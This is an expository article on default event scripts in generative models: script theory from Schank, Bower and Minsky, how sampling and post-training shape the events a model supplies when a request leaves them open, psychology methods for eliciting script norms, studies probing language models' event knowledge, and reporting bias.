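# Default event scripts in generative models: how to elicit, measure and trace what a model adds when a request leaves events open

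## What is an event script, and what is a request that leaves events open?

An event script is the usual sequence of actions in a familiar situation, along with the people who take part, the things they use and the way it normally ends. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) illustrated this in *Scripts in Memory for Text* with a short story in which John goes into a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. Readers know, without being told, that John ate the lasagna, that he spoke to a waiter or waitress, and that he got a bill for the meal. If he later turns up with tomato stains on his shirt, they can guess that the stains came from the lasagna.

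When somebody asks a generative model, a system that produces text, pictures or video, for a story about dinner in a restaurant, the request leaves the same gaps. The model has to write out many of the events that a reader would fill in silently, and the user has not said which ones.

### Scripts, slots and defaults

The theory dates from the 1970s, when researchers who wanted computers to follow simple stories found that the programs needed a great deal of knowledge about the world. Schank and Abelson (1977), in *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding*, proposed that people organise part of this knowledge around hundreds of stereotyped situations, such as riding a bus or visiting a dentist. Their restaurant script, in the version that Bower and colleagues adapted from the book, has these parts:

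| Part of the script | In a restaurant | In the story about John |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner | John is the customer |
| Props | tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip | the food is lasagna |
| Entry conditions | the customer is hungry and has money | not mentioned |
| Scenes | entering, ordering, eating, exiting | no mention of eating |
| Results | the customer is fed and has less money, the owner has more | not mentioned |

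A slot is a part of the script that a particular case fills in. John fills the customer slot and lasagna the food slot. In the 1975 paper *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank defined a script as a structure made of slots and requirements on what can fill them. The waiter slot, for instance, takes a living human of either sex who is dressed for the job, which rules out a suit of armour. Schank added that what fills one slot affects what can fill another.

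Schank also saw evidence of scripts in ordinary language. After "John went into the restaurant", a writer can mention "the waitress" and "the chef" without introducing them, because they are already part of the script. A script can include alternative paths. A customer can order from a waiter or take a tray along a cafeteria counter, and can pay at the table or at the till. For Schank, these paths meet again at the events that define the script, which in a restaurant are eating and paying. Bower and colleagues were less sure that any events define a script. Since someone can go to a restaurant and not eat, they preferred to describe events as more or less characteristic.

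The term "default", for the value a slot holds when nothing has been specified, comes from Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974). Minsky's "frames" were closely related to scripts, and their slots normally come with a default already filled in, attached loosely so that better information can displace it. *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, 1986) took up the proposal that each slot has a distribution of possible values rather than a single fixed value, with the most probable one as its default. The distribution shifts with whatever fills the other slots. For example, people's default bathroom is very small and their default living room much larger, so a guess about a room's size changes when somebody mentions a bathtub.

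### Requests that leave a slot open

That last version of the idea applies to generative models almost unchanged. Let x be the user's request and z the value that the output gives to a slot the request leaves open, such as who the doctor is or how the visit ends. The model's event prior is p(z | x), the probability of each value of z given the request. The default is the most probable value.

A single output is only one draw from this distribution. We can estimate the distribution by sending the same request many times and counting how often each event fills the slot. If we request a story about a visit to the doctor 100 times and the test results are harmless in 70 of the stories, the estimated probability of that outcome is 0.7, and it is the default.

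A request is underspecified when it leaves open at least one slot that the output must fill. Which slots must be filled depends on the medium. A written story about a visit to the doctor can leave out the doctor's age, but a picture of the visit will almost always suggest one, and a video must also show events in some order. The same short request can therefore leave many more slots open for a video than for a paragraph.

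Some requests, such as "Write a story", don't name a situation, so they don't call up a routine like eating at a restaurant. Schank distinguished scripts from the more general knowledge of goals and plans that people use when events are new to them. His example was a man who wants to become chief supervisor at a plant and goes to get some arsenic. Still, a story needs a character, a place, some trouble and an ending, and we can treat each as a slot and count its values in the same way.

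The most open prompts have no subject at all. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave language models minimal, topic-neutral inputs and found that each model family tended to produce different topics. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models produced programming content 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Meta's Llama models most often produced literary content, at 9.1%, while Qwen models frequently produced multiple-choice questions. So p(z | x) can be far from uniform even when x is nearly empty.

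### Sampling and temperature

Outputs differ from run to run because chance enters into making them. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score s(w) for every token w in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This drawing is called sampling. The new token joins the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. A setting called temperature, T, governs the conversion:

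p(w) = exp(s(w) / T) / Σ exp(s(v) / T), where the sum runs over every token v.

At temperature T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely word, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. For example, if three possible next words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely word approaches 1. Some systems also exclude the least likely tokens, for example by sampling only from the k most probable (top-k sampling). *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) points out in a discussion of style that this can make an unusual continuation impossible rather than just unlikely.

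An event is rarely a single token, so temperature affects the event prior indirectly. Whether John gets food poisoning may depend on one unusual word in the second sentence that makes trouble more likely a page later. Small effects can also accumulate. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had a language model continue passages of web text and measured its uncertainty about the next token. At temperature 1, the uncertainty stayed roughly level. At lower temperatures, it fell as the text went on, because a run of unsurprising tokens makes the next one easier to predict. An event prior therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings, and a reported default is hard to interpret without those settings.

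Many image and video models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, guided by a numerical encoding of the user's text, until a picture remains. The same text with different noise gives a different picture, so one can count slot values over a batch of pictures just as over a batch of stories.

### Filling and overriding

When a user asks for a story about dinner in a restaurant and the model has John pay after the meal, the model has supplied an event that the request left open. This is filling. Overriding is the replacement of an event that the user did state. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, mentions a seafood restaurant in Boston where customers pay first and eat afterwards. Suppose a user asks for a story set in such a place, writes plainly that John pays at the counter before his food comes, and gets back a story in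 which the waiter brings the bill after dessert. Minsky's defaults were supposed to give way to better information, and here one has not. (Human memory has a similar weakness: people who read a routine in scrambled order tend to recall it in the usual one, as Bower and colleagues found.)

Filling an open slot is not an error, because the model has to put something there. The only question is how well it fills the slot, and judging that requires something to compare its choices with. Overriding an event the user specified is an error, even if the substituted event is sensible. The distinction is less clear when the user implies an event without stating it. For example, if a user asks for a story about John set in a burger bar, the setting suggests that he pays before he eats, but the user hasn't said so.

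### Where a default can come from

A default can enter at three places: pretraining, post-training and the product around the model.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, on a very large body of data. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which rewards continuations that are frequent in the training text. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* concludes that topics frequent in training will tend to be frequent in the output. This is an inference from how training works, not a measurement. However, what is frequent in text may not be frequent in life. Bower and colleagues remark that people usually leave out what their listeners already know. For example, a writer says that a man ate his soup, but not that he lifted the spoon and blew on it. When a text spends a whole page on a restaurant visit, something unusual probably happened there. A model could therefore learn some of its defaults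 from unusual events.

Post-training follows pretraining and uses example answers, preference data (pairs of answers marked by which one is better) or rewards. It turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions, but it can also narrow what the model produces. G. and Lindsey compared a base model (pretraining only) with its post-trained version on eight prompts like "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each model at temperature 1. On all eight prompts, the post-trained model gave fewer distinct answers, and its most common answer made up a larger share of the 50.

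The post-trained model's topic also seemed to be fixed before the first word. When G. and Lindsey forced its answer to open on a topic they chose, such as haggis, the rest of the answer was less predictable than when the same opening followed a direct question about haggis. The base model showed the opposite effect. The prompts were simple, the models were well behind the best of the time, and a favourite food is a smaller choice than the ending of a story. But the prompt left the food open just as a story request can leave the ending open, and the comparison between the two models indicates that at least part of the narrowing happens after pretraining.

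The product layer is everything that a company puts between the user and the model. A system prompt is the instructions that the operator places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. Prompt revision is the rewriting of the request, without telling the user, before the model generates from it. For example, a user might type "a visit to the doctor" while the image model receives four lines about a sunlit clinic and a smiling woman with a stethoscope. The picture then comes from p(z | s, x′), where s is the system prompt and x′ is the revised request, although the user believes it comes from p(z | x). The revision may fill a slot that x left open, in which case the "default" in the picture comes from whatever rewrote the request.

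The setting of a request can considerably change what a model writes about, even when the wording stays the same. In an experiment in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), the same 20 models received the prompt "Write about anything you want" in two settings. When it was a plain request for text, the models wrote essays that tended towards the same abstract keywords. When they had an empty computing environment with a command line and web search, their frequent topics were the Mandelbrot set, the Game of Life, pictures made of typed characters and NASA missions.

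An output doesn't show which stage its defaults came from. One way to check is to send the same request to the base model, the post-trained model and the finished product, and see where the favoured value first appears. This requires access to all three, which outsiders often lack.

### Whether the model stores a script

Schank and Abelson used "script" to mean a structure in memory, not just a pattern in behaviour. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) presented SAM, a program that used such structures to understand stories. On this view, a story about a restaurant can be reduced to the name of the script and a list of fillers. Schank later said that restaurant, lobster, John and the name of the place should be enough to regenerate a rather dull story.

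"Script" has a weaker meaning when applied to generative models. A model has a restaurant script if its restaurant stories mostly follow a certain order and include certain people, however the model produces this pattern.

Schank gave one good reason for this caution. Bower and colleagues had found that people mix up stories about the dentist with stories about the doctor, which is hard to explain if each has its own stored script. By 1980 Schank had concluded that people put a dentist script together when they need it, from more general knowledge about waiting rooms, professionals and bills, rather than storing it in one piece.

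Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that "schemata are not things", using "schemata" as a general term for scripts, frames and similar structures. They built a network of 40 room descriptors, such as "bathtub" and "typewriter", and set the connection strengths from 80 descriptions of rooms given by two people. These connections make the network tend towards combinations of descriptors that go together, without any part of it standing for, say, a kitchen.

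A present-day language model also consists of connection strengths, so experiments are needed to find out whether anything inside it corresponds to a script. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, searched three fairly small models for components that are more active when a text is more story-like, and found thousands. In the two models whose writing they tested, switching off one class of these components reduced how story-like the output was by more than switching off the same number of random components. Judging by their automatically generated descriptions, many of the components seem to respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences. Being story-like is also a very general property, and Liu and colleagues did not test for anything as specific as a stored routine in which the bill comes after the food.

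## How do psychologists find out which scripts people hold?

Schank and Abelson's restaurant script was their own account of what happens in a restaurant. To find out whether other people would give a similar account, Bower and colleagues ran seven experiments. In some, they asked people to describe a routine or divide it into parts. In others, they gave people a text about a routine and looked at what the readers added, moved or forgot. A language model also takes in and produces text, so researchers can give it most of the same tasks, although the results don't always mean the same thing.

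### Asking for a list

Schank and Abelson had described a script as something like a completely common, boring story, so Bower and colleagues first asked students to write one about a lecture or a visit to the doctor. The answers varied widely. Students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures, or describe the frustration of a long wait to see the doctor. The researchers got much better results when they instead asked students to list, in order, about 20 things people generally do at a lecture, from arriving to leaving.

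The word "story" probably caused this problem. People expect a story to have a point, and a routine visit to the doctor doesn't have one, so the students added one. People asked for a story write what they find worth telling, while people asked for a list write what they think usually happens. The same could be true of a model. If its stories about doctors are full of bad news, it may still list accurately what happens at an ordinary appointment, and a researcher who tried only one kind of request would get a misleading picture of its defaults.

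Smaller changes to the instructions can also affect how many actions people name. Hue and Erickson (1991), in *Normative Studies of Sequence Strength and Scene Structure of 30 Scripts*, describe an experiment in which Barsalou and Sewell asked people to list the actions of a routine from first to last, from last to first, from most to least central, or in whatever order they came to mind. People named more actions when listing from first to last.

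For the main study, 161 Stanford undergraduates each wrote a list for one of five situations: shopping for groceries, getting up and leaving for school, eating at a fancy restaurant, attending a lecture or visiting a doctor. Bower and colleagues merged paraphrases and counted how many students named each action. If n(a) of the N students who wrote about a situation name action a, the frequency of that action is

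f(a) = n(a) / N.

Few actions were listed by only one student. The restaurant lists contained 730 mentions of actions, and only four had no match in another student's list. The lists for visiting a doctor, which came from the smallest group (24 students), had 36 unmatched mentions out of 528. The researchers also split each group in half and correlated how often the two halves mentioned each action. The correlations ranged from .80 for the doctor visit to .88 for the restaurant, so a second group of similar students would probably have produced much the same norms.

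No sharp line separates the actions that belong to a script from those that don't. The share of students naming each action declined gradually from the most common actions to the rarest, with a gap near 25%. Bower and colleagues therefore kept every action that at least a quarter of the students had named, a criterion they called lenient. This left 22 to 25 actions for each situation. At the doctor's, the most common were checking in with the receptionist, sitting down, reading a magazine, being tested by the nurse, being examined by the doctor and leaving.

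Norms like these can serve as a reference distribution to compare a model's defaults with, but they cover only routine events. The doctor list goes from the examination to getting dressed, getting medicine and making another appointment, with no entry for what the doctor finds. To find out whether a model gives too many of its patients a serious illness, a researcher would have to ask people about that separately.

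### Deciding which answers are the same

The frequency f(a) depends on what counts as one action. Suppose 15% of people write that they pay in cash and another 15% write that they pay by card. Neither action reaches the 25% threshold, but "pay" does, with 30%.

For *DeScript*, Wanzare, Zarcone and colleagues (2016) paid 320 online workers, all native English speakers, to describe everyday activities in 5 to 16 short steps. They collected about 100 descriptions of each of 40 activities. To see how similar the descriptions were, they measured the word overlap between pairs, from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words). The average was 0.46 for taking a shower and 0.2 for renovating a room. They remark that everyone knows about showers, but people don't all share expertise in renovating rooms or do it in the same way.

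Wanzare and colleagues grouped steps by their function in the activity. For a bus ride, they grouped "scan bus pass", "pay for fare" and "show driver ticket" together as the paying event. This works for studying whether the passenger pays, but it loses the difference between someone who already has a ticket and someone who buys one. Four trained annotators sorted the descriptions of ten activities this way, producing 12 to 24 groups per activity.

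They also discarded about 10.5% of the steps. Some had little to do with the activity, such as "pray your bus is on time", and others appeared in only one person's description. Removing one-off events is reasonable for finding the typical routine, but it would be a poor rule for a study looking for rare but harmful events in a model's outputs.

Even with a fixed rule, people disagree about which steps match. Wanzare and colleagues asked online workers to link steps in one description to steps in another, with three workers for each pair of descriptions. When all three looked for a single match, at least two chose the same one in 80% of cases. The figure was 86% for grocery shopping and 66% for borrowing a library book. If one person writes "find the book on the shelf" and another writes "select a book" and then "take the book off the shelf", it isn't obvious which of the second person's steps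 matches the first person's.

Once researchers have grouped the steps, they can also use the descriptions to estimate which events tend to follow which. Lemke, Schäfer and Reich (2021), in *Modeling the predictive potential of extralinguistic context with script knowledge*, used DeScript to estimate p(e_j | e_i), the probability that event e_j comes directly after event e_i. Earlier researchers had often written their test materials from intuition, and Lemke and colleagues wanted estimates closer to what an average participant knows. Researchers could estimate the same probabilities from a model's stories and compare the two sets, provided they use the same rule to group the steps in both.

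### How fixed the order is

According to *A Variational Approach to Scripts* (Albarracin, Constant and colleagues, 2021), researchers use "script" in a strong and a weak sense. A strong script prescribes a sequence of actions, while a weak one only holds information about what a person is likely to meet in a situation. Activities also differ in how fixed their order is. Customers have to order a meal before it arrives, but the bands, dogs and police horses in a parade can come in any order.

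Hue and Erickson measured how strongly ordered the actions are in 30 routines of 12 actions each. Twelve actions make 66 pairs, and for each pair they asked 16 students which action comes earlier. A routine's sequence strength is the share of these 1,056 judgements that agree with a previously published order. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0.5 means that the actions have no particular order. Grocery shopping scored 0.98, while washing one's hair and taking a photograph each scored 0.81. The average was 0.88, and all 30 routines had a fairly strong order.

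Some of the disagreement came from the wording. In the routine for changing a bed, "tuck in corners" could refer to the bottom sheet, the top sheet or the blankets. In other cases, the disagreement came from the published order. When Hue and Erickson had a computer search for the order that best fitted the students' judgements, the score for hair washing rose from .81 to .92. Researchers should therefore check that people agree on the right order of events before marking a model down for getting it wrong.

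Bower and colleagues tested whether people impose the usual order on a text that departs from it. Their first attempt, in which they scrambled all 12 actions of a routine, failed. Students who later tried to reconstruct the sequence put the actions in an almost random order. They said they had remembered the list as "all mixed up" and had tried to keep it that way.

In the second attempt, 12 students studied lists in which most actions were in their usual places but some, usually four, had swapped positions. They were then given the cards shuffled and had to restore the order they had seen. They put 50% of the actions that had been in their usual places in exactly the right position, but only 18% of the misplaced ones. The figure was 30% for activities without a usual order, such as a parade, so knowing a script helped with actions that followed it and hurt with those that didn't. The misplaced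 actions moved about 48% of the way back to their normal positions.

This resembles overriding in a model, because the text stated one order and the reader gave back another. Serial reproduction, in which each person retells the previous person's version, relies on the same drift. The test needs some changes to suit a language model, because the students had to remember ten lists, but a model can copy a list that is still in its input. Asking the model to write a new story from the list would be a harder test, because it would have to produce the events itself.

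If people hold a script's order in memory, reading about one action might prepare them for the next. Bower and colleagues had 54 students read short texts line by line on a screen and timed how long they took to read certain sentences. Students took 2,600 milliseconds on average when the sentence before had described the immediately preceding action in the script, 2,730 when the text had skipped one action, and 2,681 when it had skipped two. Only the difference between the first two averages was statistically reliable. Students may expect the very next action a little more than later ones, but there was no sign that expectation fades gradually with distance.

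In the same experiment, students seemed to read faster as they got further into a script, but only when reading time was measured per syllable. They spent longer on the later test sentences than on the earlier ones (2,818 against 2,424 milliseconds). The later sentences had the same number of words but more syllables, and the time per syllable fell from 170 to 152 milliseconds. With a language model, one can often read off the probability it gives to the next sentence instead of measuring reading time. That probability depends on the sentence's wording and length as well as on the event, so comparisons between events need to account for both.

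### Where one event ends and the next begins

Readers also divide a routine into parts. Bower and colleagues gave 30 students ten stories about routines and asked them to mark the end of each part with a slash, without telling them how many parts to look for. In the story about Diane's visit to the doctor, 22 students put a slash after the doctor wrote a prescription and left. None put one between the nurse asking her to undress and the nurse weighing her. When the researchers split the students in half, the two groups' slash counts correlated at .94 or higher for every story.

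They treated a place as a boundary if at least ten of the 30 students had marked it, which gave three to five boundaries per story. Each part between boundaries could be summarized in one sentence: Diane went to the doctor's office, she waited, she went through the preliminaries, the doctor examined her, and she left. A count of the events in a model's story could use either these scenes or the smaller actions within them, and two stories with the same scenes may differ in most of their smaller actions.

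Hue and Erickson repeated the task with bare lists of actions instead of stories. Agreement was lower, with correlations from .52 to .97 and an average of .80. They also discuss an objection by Mandler and Murphy, who found that changes to a story's length, sentence structure and punctuation greatly influenced where people saw boundaries. Hue and Erickson replied that their own students largely agreed with one another, and that the scenes also predicted disagreements about order, which were more common for two actions from the same scene. This is decent evidence that scenes don't depend only on punctuation. But the objection still matters for generated stories, since a model's paragraph breaks could influence where readers think a scene ends.

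For films and videos, researchers usually ask viewers to press a button whenever one meaningful event ends and another begins. This method is central to Event Segmentation Theory, which the psychologist Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues developed. *Temporal dedifferentiation of neural states with age during naturalistic viewing* (2025) summarizes the theory as saying that viewers form an "event model", a representation of what is happening now, and use it to predict what comes next. When the predictions fail, viewers perceive a boundary and update the model. Unlike a script, an event model concerns a particular occasion, although general knowledge helps to build it.

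Loschky, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The role of event understanding in guiding attentional selection in real-world scenes*, use the opening of Orson Welles's film *Touch of Evil* to illustrate how understanding an earlier event can change what viewers look at. Somebody puts a time bomb in a car, and the owners get in and drive off. Later the camera follows a couple on foot while the car comes in and out of view. Viewers who kept the bomb in mind looked at the boot of the car as well as at the couple, which a computer model of what catches the eye did not predict.

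*PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* (2022) measured how well each viewer agreed with the rest by dividing each video into one-second bins. Let x(t) be 1 if the viewer pressed the button in second t and 0 otherwise, and let q(t) be the share of the whole group that pressed in that second. The viewer's agreement score is the correlation between x and q, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 to be fairer to people who press very rarely or very often.

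Agreement also seems to depend on the event itself. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* (2024), a separate group of people gave higher strength ratings to boundaries that more viewers had marked. Still, most viewers needn't mark a moment for it to count as a boundary. In the scene from *Touch of Evil*, the moments that Loschky and colleagues count as boundaries were marked by more than 23% of viewers, compared with under 4% for moments between boundaries. If viewers did the same task with generated videos, researchers could check whether the expected scenes are there before asking which events fill them.

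### What people remember without having read it

People also reveal their scripts by remembering things that a text never mentioned. Bower and colleagues wrote three short stories about each of nine routines. For visiting a health professional, the stories were about a doctor, a dentist and a chiropractor. Apart from the beginning and end, the three stories described different actions. For instance, John checked in with the receptionist in the doctor story, but the dentist story didn't mention Bill checking in.

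Eighteen students at a state university in Sacramento each read 18 of the stories and, after a 20-minute task, wrote down what they remembered. In a second experiment, 45 Stanford students rated sentences from 1 ("very sure I did not read this") to 7 ("very sure I did read it"). The results depended on how many versions of the same routine a student had read:

| Versions read | Share of recalled actions that were in the script but not in the story | Rating of stated actions | Rating of unstated script actions | Rating of false statements |
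|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 31% | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 28% | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

After students read one version, about a fifth of what they recalled was not in the text. Reading a second version increased this share, but a third version increased it little further, and Bower and colleagues had no explanation for the levelling-off.

Some of these errors were simple mix-ups between John and Bill, but others were more abstract. For example, a nurse who checks blood pressure and a hygienist who x-rays teeth do different things, but both carry out the preliminaries before the main examination. Students gave unstated actions of this kind an average rating of 2.73 if they had read only one version and 4.73 if they had read two or three. The researchers noticed this distinction only after collecting the data and had not balanced the test items for it, so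 the size of the effect is uncertain.

Bower and colleagues considered two explanations. In the first, the reader builds a complete copy of the script for each story, filling in the missing actions, and later forgets which actions the text stated. This explains the false memories, but not why reading about the dentist affects memory for the doctor story, since each story has its own copy. They preferred the second explanation, in which the reader stores only the stated actions for each story, but also activates the matching actions in a general script that the stories share. Activation from different stories adds up, and the reader can't tell which story it came from. A researcher who asks a model for several related stories in one conversation may face a similar problem, because the earlier stories are part of the input for the later ones.

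Another account, "script pointer plus tag", holds that the memory of a restaurant visit consists of a pointer to the general restaurant script and a tag for each action that isn't typical of it. If only the tags distinguish one visit from another, people shouldn't be able to tell whether a very typical action was in the story. Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979), in *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities*, confirmed this in two experiments. The more typical an action was, the more often people falsely recognised it, but typicality didn't predict how often they recognised actions that were in the story.

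Nakamura, Graesser and colleagues (1985), in *Script processing in a natural situation*, tested a later version of the account in a live lecture. The lecturer carried out some actions that belong to a lecture, such as pointing to the blackboard, and some that don't, such as bending a coffee stirrer. Two classes, with 40 students in total, saw different sets of actions and then took a surprise memory test that covered both sets. While the students were out of the room, an assistant removed clues such as the writing on the board.

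For actions that belong to a lecture, students said they recognised 66% of those they had seen and 62% of those they hadn't, so they could barely tell the difference. For irrelevant actions, the figures were 56% and 23%. Students did better on these because they were much less likely to falsely recognise actions that hadn't taken place, not because they recognised more of those that had.

This helps explain a result of Bower and colleagues that might seem to conflict with it. They added two kinds of unusual material, interruptions and irrelevant details, to six stories about routines and asked 24 students to recall the stories. Students recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the ordinary script actions and 32% of the irrelevant details. An interruption could be an obstacle, such as a menu in French that the customer can't read, an error, such as a hot dog in place of a hamburger, or a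 distraction, such as soup spilled on the customer. Students recalled obstacles and distractions better than errors, although it isn't clear that this would hold for other stories. They best recalled events that interfered with what the character was trying to do, and being unusual was evidently not enough to make something easy to recall.

### Whose scripts these are

Most participants in these experiments were American students, and Bower and colleagues claimed reliability only for a homogeneous group like Stanford undergraduates. The DeScript participants were online workers, but all were native English speakers. Age may matter less, at least for dividing up a film. In *Aging alters neural activity at event boundaries in the hippocampus* (2020), agreement was similar among 14 older adults (.69) and among 14 younger adults (.73), though these samples are too small to rule out a difference.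 Norms can also go out of date. For example, reading a magazine in a doctor's waiting room would probably be less common now that people have phones.

Lists leave out what people don't think to mention. Bower and colleagues give the example of taking off one's shoes before entering a Japanese restaurant, which a traditional Japanese person would rarely mention but a Western visitor notices at once. Their restaurant norms also leave out how close the waiter stands and when a customer may share a table with a stranger. A picture of a waiter serving a customer shows how close the waiter stands, so researchers studying image and video models would need to watch or photograph real situations, or show people pictures and ask what looks wrong.

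Schank's later view, that people put a script together when they need it, could apply to the listing task too. Kintsch and Mannes (1987), in *Generating Scripts From Memory*, simulated how people list the events of a routine such as going to a grocery store. Their program generated these lists by retrieving items from a store of knowledge that contained no ready-made scripts.

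## Do language models know what usually happens?

A language model, like Bower and colleagues' students, can know what usually happens and still write about something else when asked for a story.

This is possible because the model's probabilities depend on the request. Let a be a harmless result and b a serious illness. A model can satisfy

p(a | "At most check-ups, the doctor finds") > p(b | "At most check-ups, the doctor finds")

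and also

p(b | "Write a story about a check-up") > p(a | "Write a story about a check-up").

A model that passes a test of script knowledge may still add unusual events by default. Failing the test is more informative, because a model that can't tell which event is usual can't reliably choose it. Most research so far has tested script knowledge by having models list events, comparing the probabilities they give to sentences, or asking them questions.

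### Listing and ordering the steps of a routine

*What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?* (Sancheti and Rudinger, 2021) tested GPT-2, BART and T5 on the listing task with 16 prompts, such as one that introduced "an ordered sequence of events that occur when you bake a cake". BART and T5 produced nothing usable. One of GPT-2's lists had the cake served at the table in step 3 and moved to the oven in step 6. GPT-2 did better when the prompt included the first two steps, but then it often repeated itself.

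They scored the lists against the DeScript descriptions with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts, on a scale from 0 to 100. With prompts alone, GPT-2 averaged between 3 and 6, depending on the prompt. After training on DeScript lists for other activities, it averaged 31 to 32. Adding models that removed irrelevant and repeated steps and corrected the order raised the average to between 33 and 35.

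A copy of GPT-2 that started from random weights and had the same training on DeScript reached only 14 to 19. Pretraining had evidently given GPT-2 something useful that the prompts failed to bring out, although part of it may just have been knowledge of English. The scores are a rough guide at best, since they didn't correlate significantly with the researchers' own ratings of a sample of lists. Even after training on DeScript, GPT-2 made some obvious mistakes, such as including renting a surfboard in its list for surfing the internet.

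Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Script Knowledge from Pre-Trained Models*, split the task into three parts to see which was hardest. They tested BERT, a model that predicts missing words, on 60 activities. For each activity, BERT had to choose the steps from a pool covering all 60, pick the first step, and identify which of two steps came earlier.

Without further training, BERT was bad at choosing the steps of an activity. It found 7% of the right steps, and fewer than 1% of its choices were correct. It picked the right first step for 18% of activities. But when given the correct steps, it scored 64 out of 100 for putting them in order, and further training barely changed this score. Jin and colleagues concluded that BERT had captured the usual order of events well, but not which events belong together.

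The ordering score is less impressive than it looks because even a random order would score well above zero. The score depends on the largest set of steps, not necessarily adjacent, that appear in the same order in both lists. If we shuffle five steps at random, this set has 2.8 steps on average, or 56% of the list. The share falls for longer lists, so BERT probably did know something about order, but it is hard to say how much without a random baseline.

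### Inferring a cause that the story leaves out

Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, tested whether models use a script to fill in a missing event, as people do. They wrote 21 short stories about everyday activities, each in three versions. In one story, a woman decides to bake a cake and later adds star-shaped sprinkles. In the first version she gets cake decorations earlier on, in the second the story makes clear that there are none, and in the third it doesn't mention them.

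The researchers timed 251 people as they read the stories. People read about the sprinkles more slowly when there were no decorations than when the woman had got some. When the story didn't mention decorations, they read about as fast as when she had some. They seem to have assumed that somebody baking a cake could have sprinkles.

Hong and colleagues measured each model's surprisal, −log p(word | the story so far), averaged over the words describing the later event. Higher surprisal means the model gave the words a lower probability. Of the more than 30 models they tested, seven, all versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Vicuna, reliably gave higher surprisal when the story ruled out the cause than when the story stated it.

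None of the seven models matched people's responses when the story left the cause out. All of them gave the sprinkles higher surprisal in that version than when the woman had got decorations. This alone needn't be a failure, because a story that has mentioned decorations is more likely to mention using them, and a good predictor of text should take that into account. The bigger problem is that no model gave the sprinkles reliably lower surprisal when the story didn't mention decorations than when it said there weren't any, and one showed the opposite. Hong and colleagues suggest that the words "cake decorations" make sprinkles more likely even in a sentence that says there are none.

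This is a small set of stories, and the models are now old. Hong and colleagues couldn't test GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities they needed.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Sentences are easier to compare than stories because two sentences can be nearly identical. In *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) tested five models released between 2018 and 2023 on 1,215 pairs of sentences. A model was right about a pair if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher score.

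The models almost always preferred "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent, though still better than chance, when both events were possible, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The sentences in each pair contain the same words, so the models had to take account of who does what. Replacing words with synonyms affected the models' scores more than switching between active and passive.

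For defaults, the comparison between likely and unlikely events is more relevant than the one between possible and impossible events, because most events that could fill a slot are possible. For example, patients do sometimes get bad news, and a model that can only rule out impossible events, such as a stethoscope examining a doctor, can't predict how often that happens to patients.

In those tests, the better sentence always described a typical event. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) also compared impossible events with possible but unusual ones, and varied whether the last word was related to the rest of the sentence. One of its sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". The table gives the range of accuracy across dozens of base models on the 154 English pairs of each type.

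| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Share of pairs in which the possible ending scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical) | stamp (unrelated) | 96–100% |
| doctor (typical) | medication (related) | 86–98% |
| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87–99% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 69–79% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68–85% |
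| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 17–43% |

In the last row, every model usually preferred the impossible event. A medication can't discover a cure, while a guest could, but "medication" fits the topic. Results in Mandarin were similar. Michaelov and colleagues followed ten sizes of the Pythia model through training, and none rose above chance on this comparison, although they generally improved on the others.

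This looks like the same weakness that Hong and colleagues found, in which words that fit the topic make an event seem likely even when it makes no sense. A model asked for a story is still unlikely to write about medications making discoveries, because both endings are improbable and it will normally write something like "doctor". The weakness could matter more when a user asks for an unusual event unrelated to the situation's usual vocabulary, since the model might write something more familiar instead. The sentence pairs don't test this directly, and they cover only one kind of impossible event, in which a thing does what only a person or an animal can do.

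### What people don't write down

Language models may make mistakes about ordinary events partly because people tend to write about what is new or unusual and leave out what everyone knows. This tendency is called reporting bias, and language model researchers usually cite a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme on it.

A simple formula shows how large the effect can be. Let w(e) be the share of real visits to the doctor that end in event e, and r(e) the chance that somebody writes about a visit with that ending. The share of written visits that end in e is then

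t(e) = w(e) r(e) / Σ w(e′) r(e′), where the sum runs over all possible endings e′.

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 doctor's visits end with harmless results and 10 with a serious diagnosis. If people write about 1% of the harmless visits and half of the serious ones, there will be about 10 accounts of harmless visits and 5 of serious ones. Serious diagnoses would then appear in a third of the accounts but only 1% of the visits. A model that learned the frequencies in this text perfectly would still greatly overestimate how often a visit ends in a serious diagnosis.

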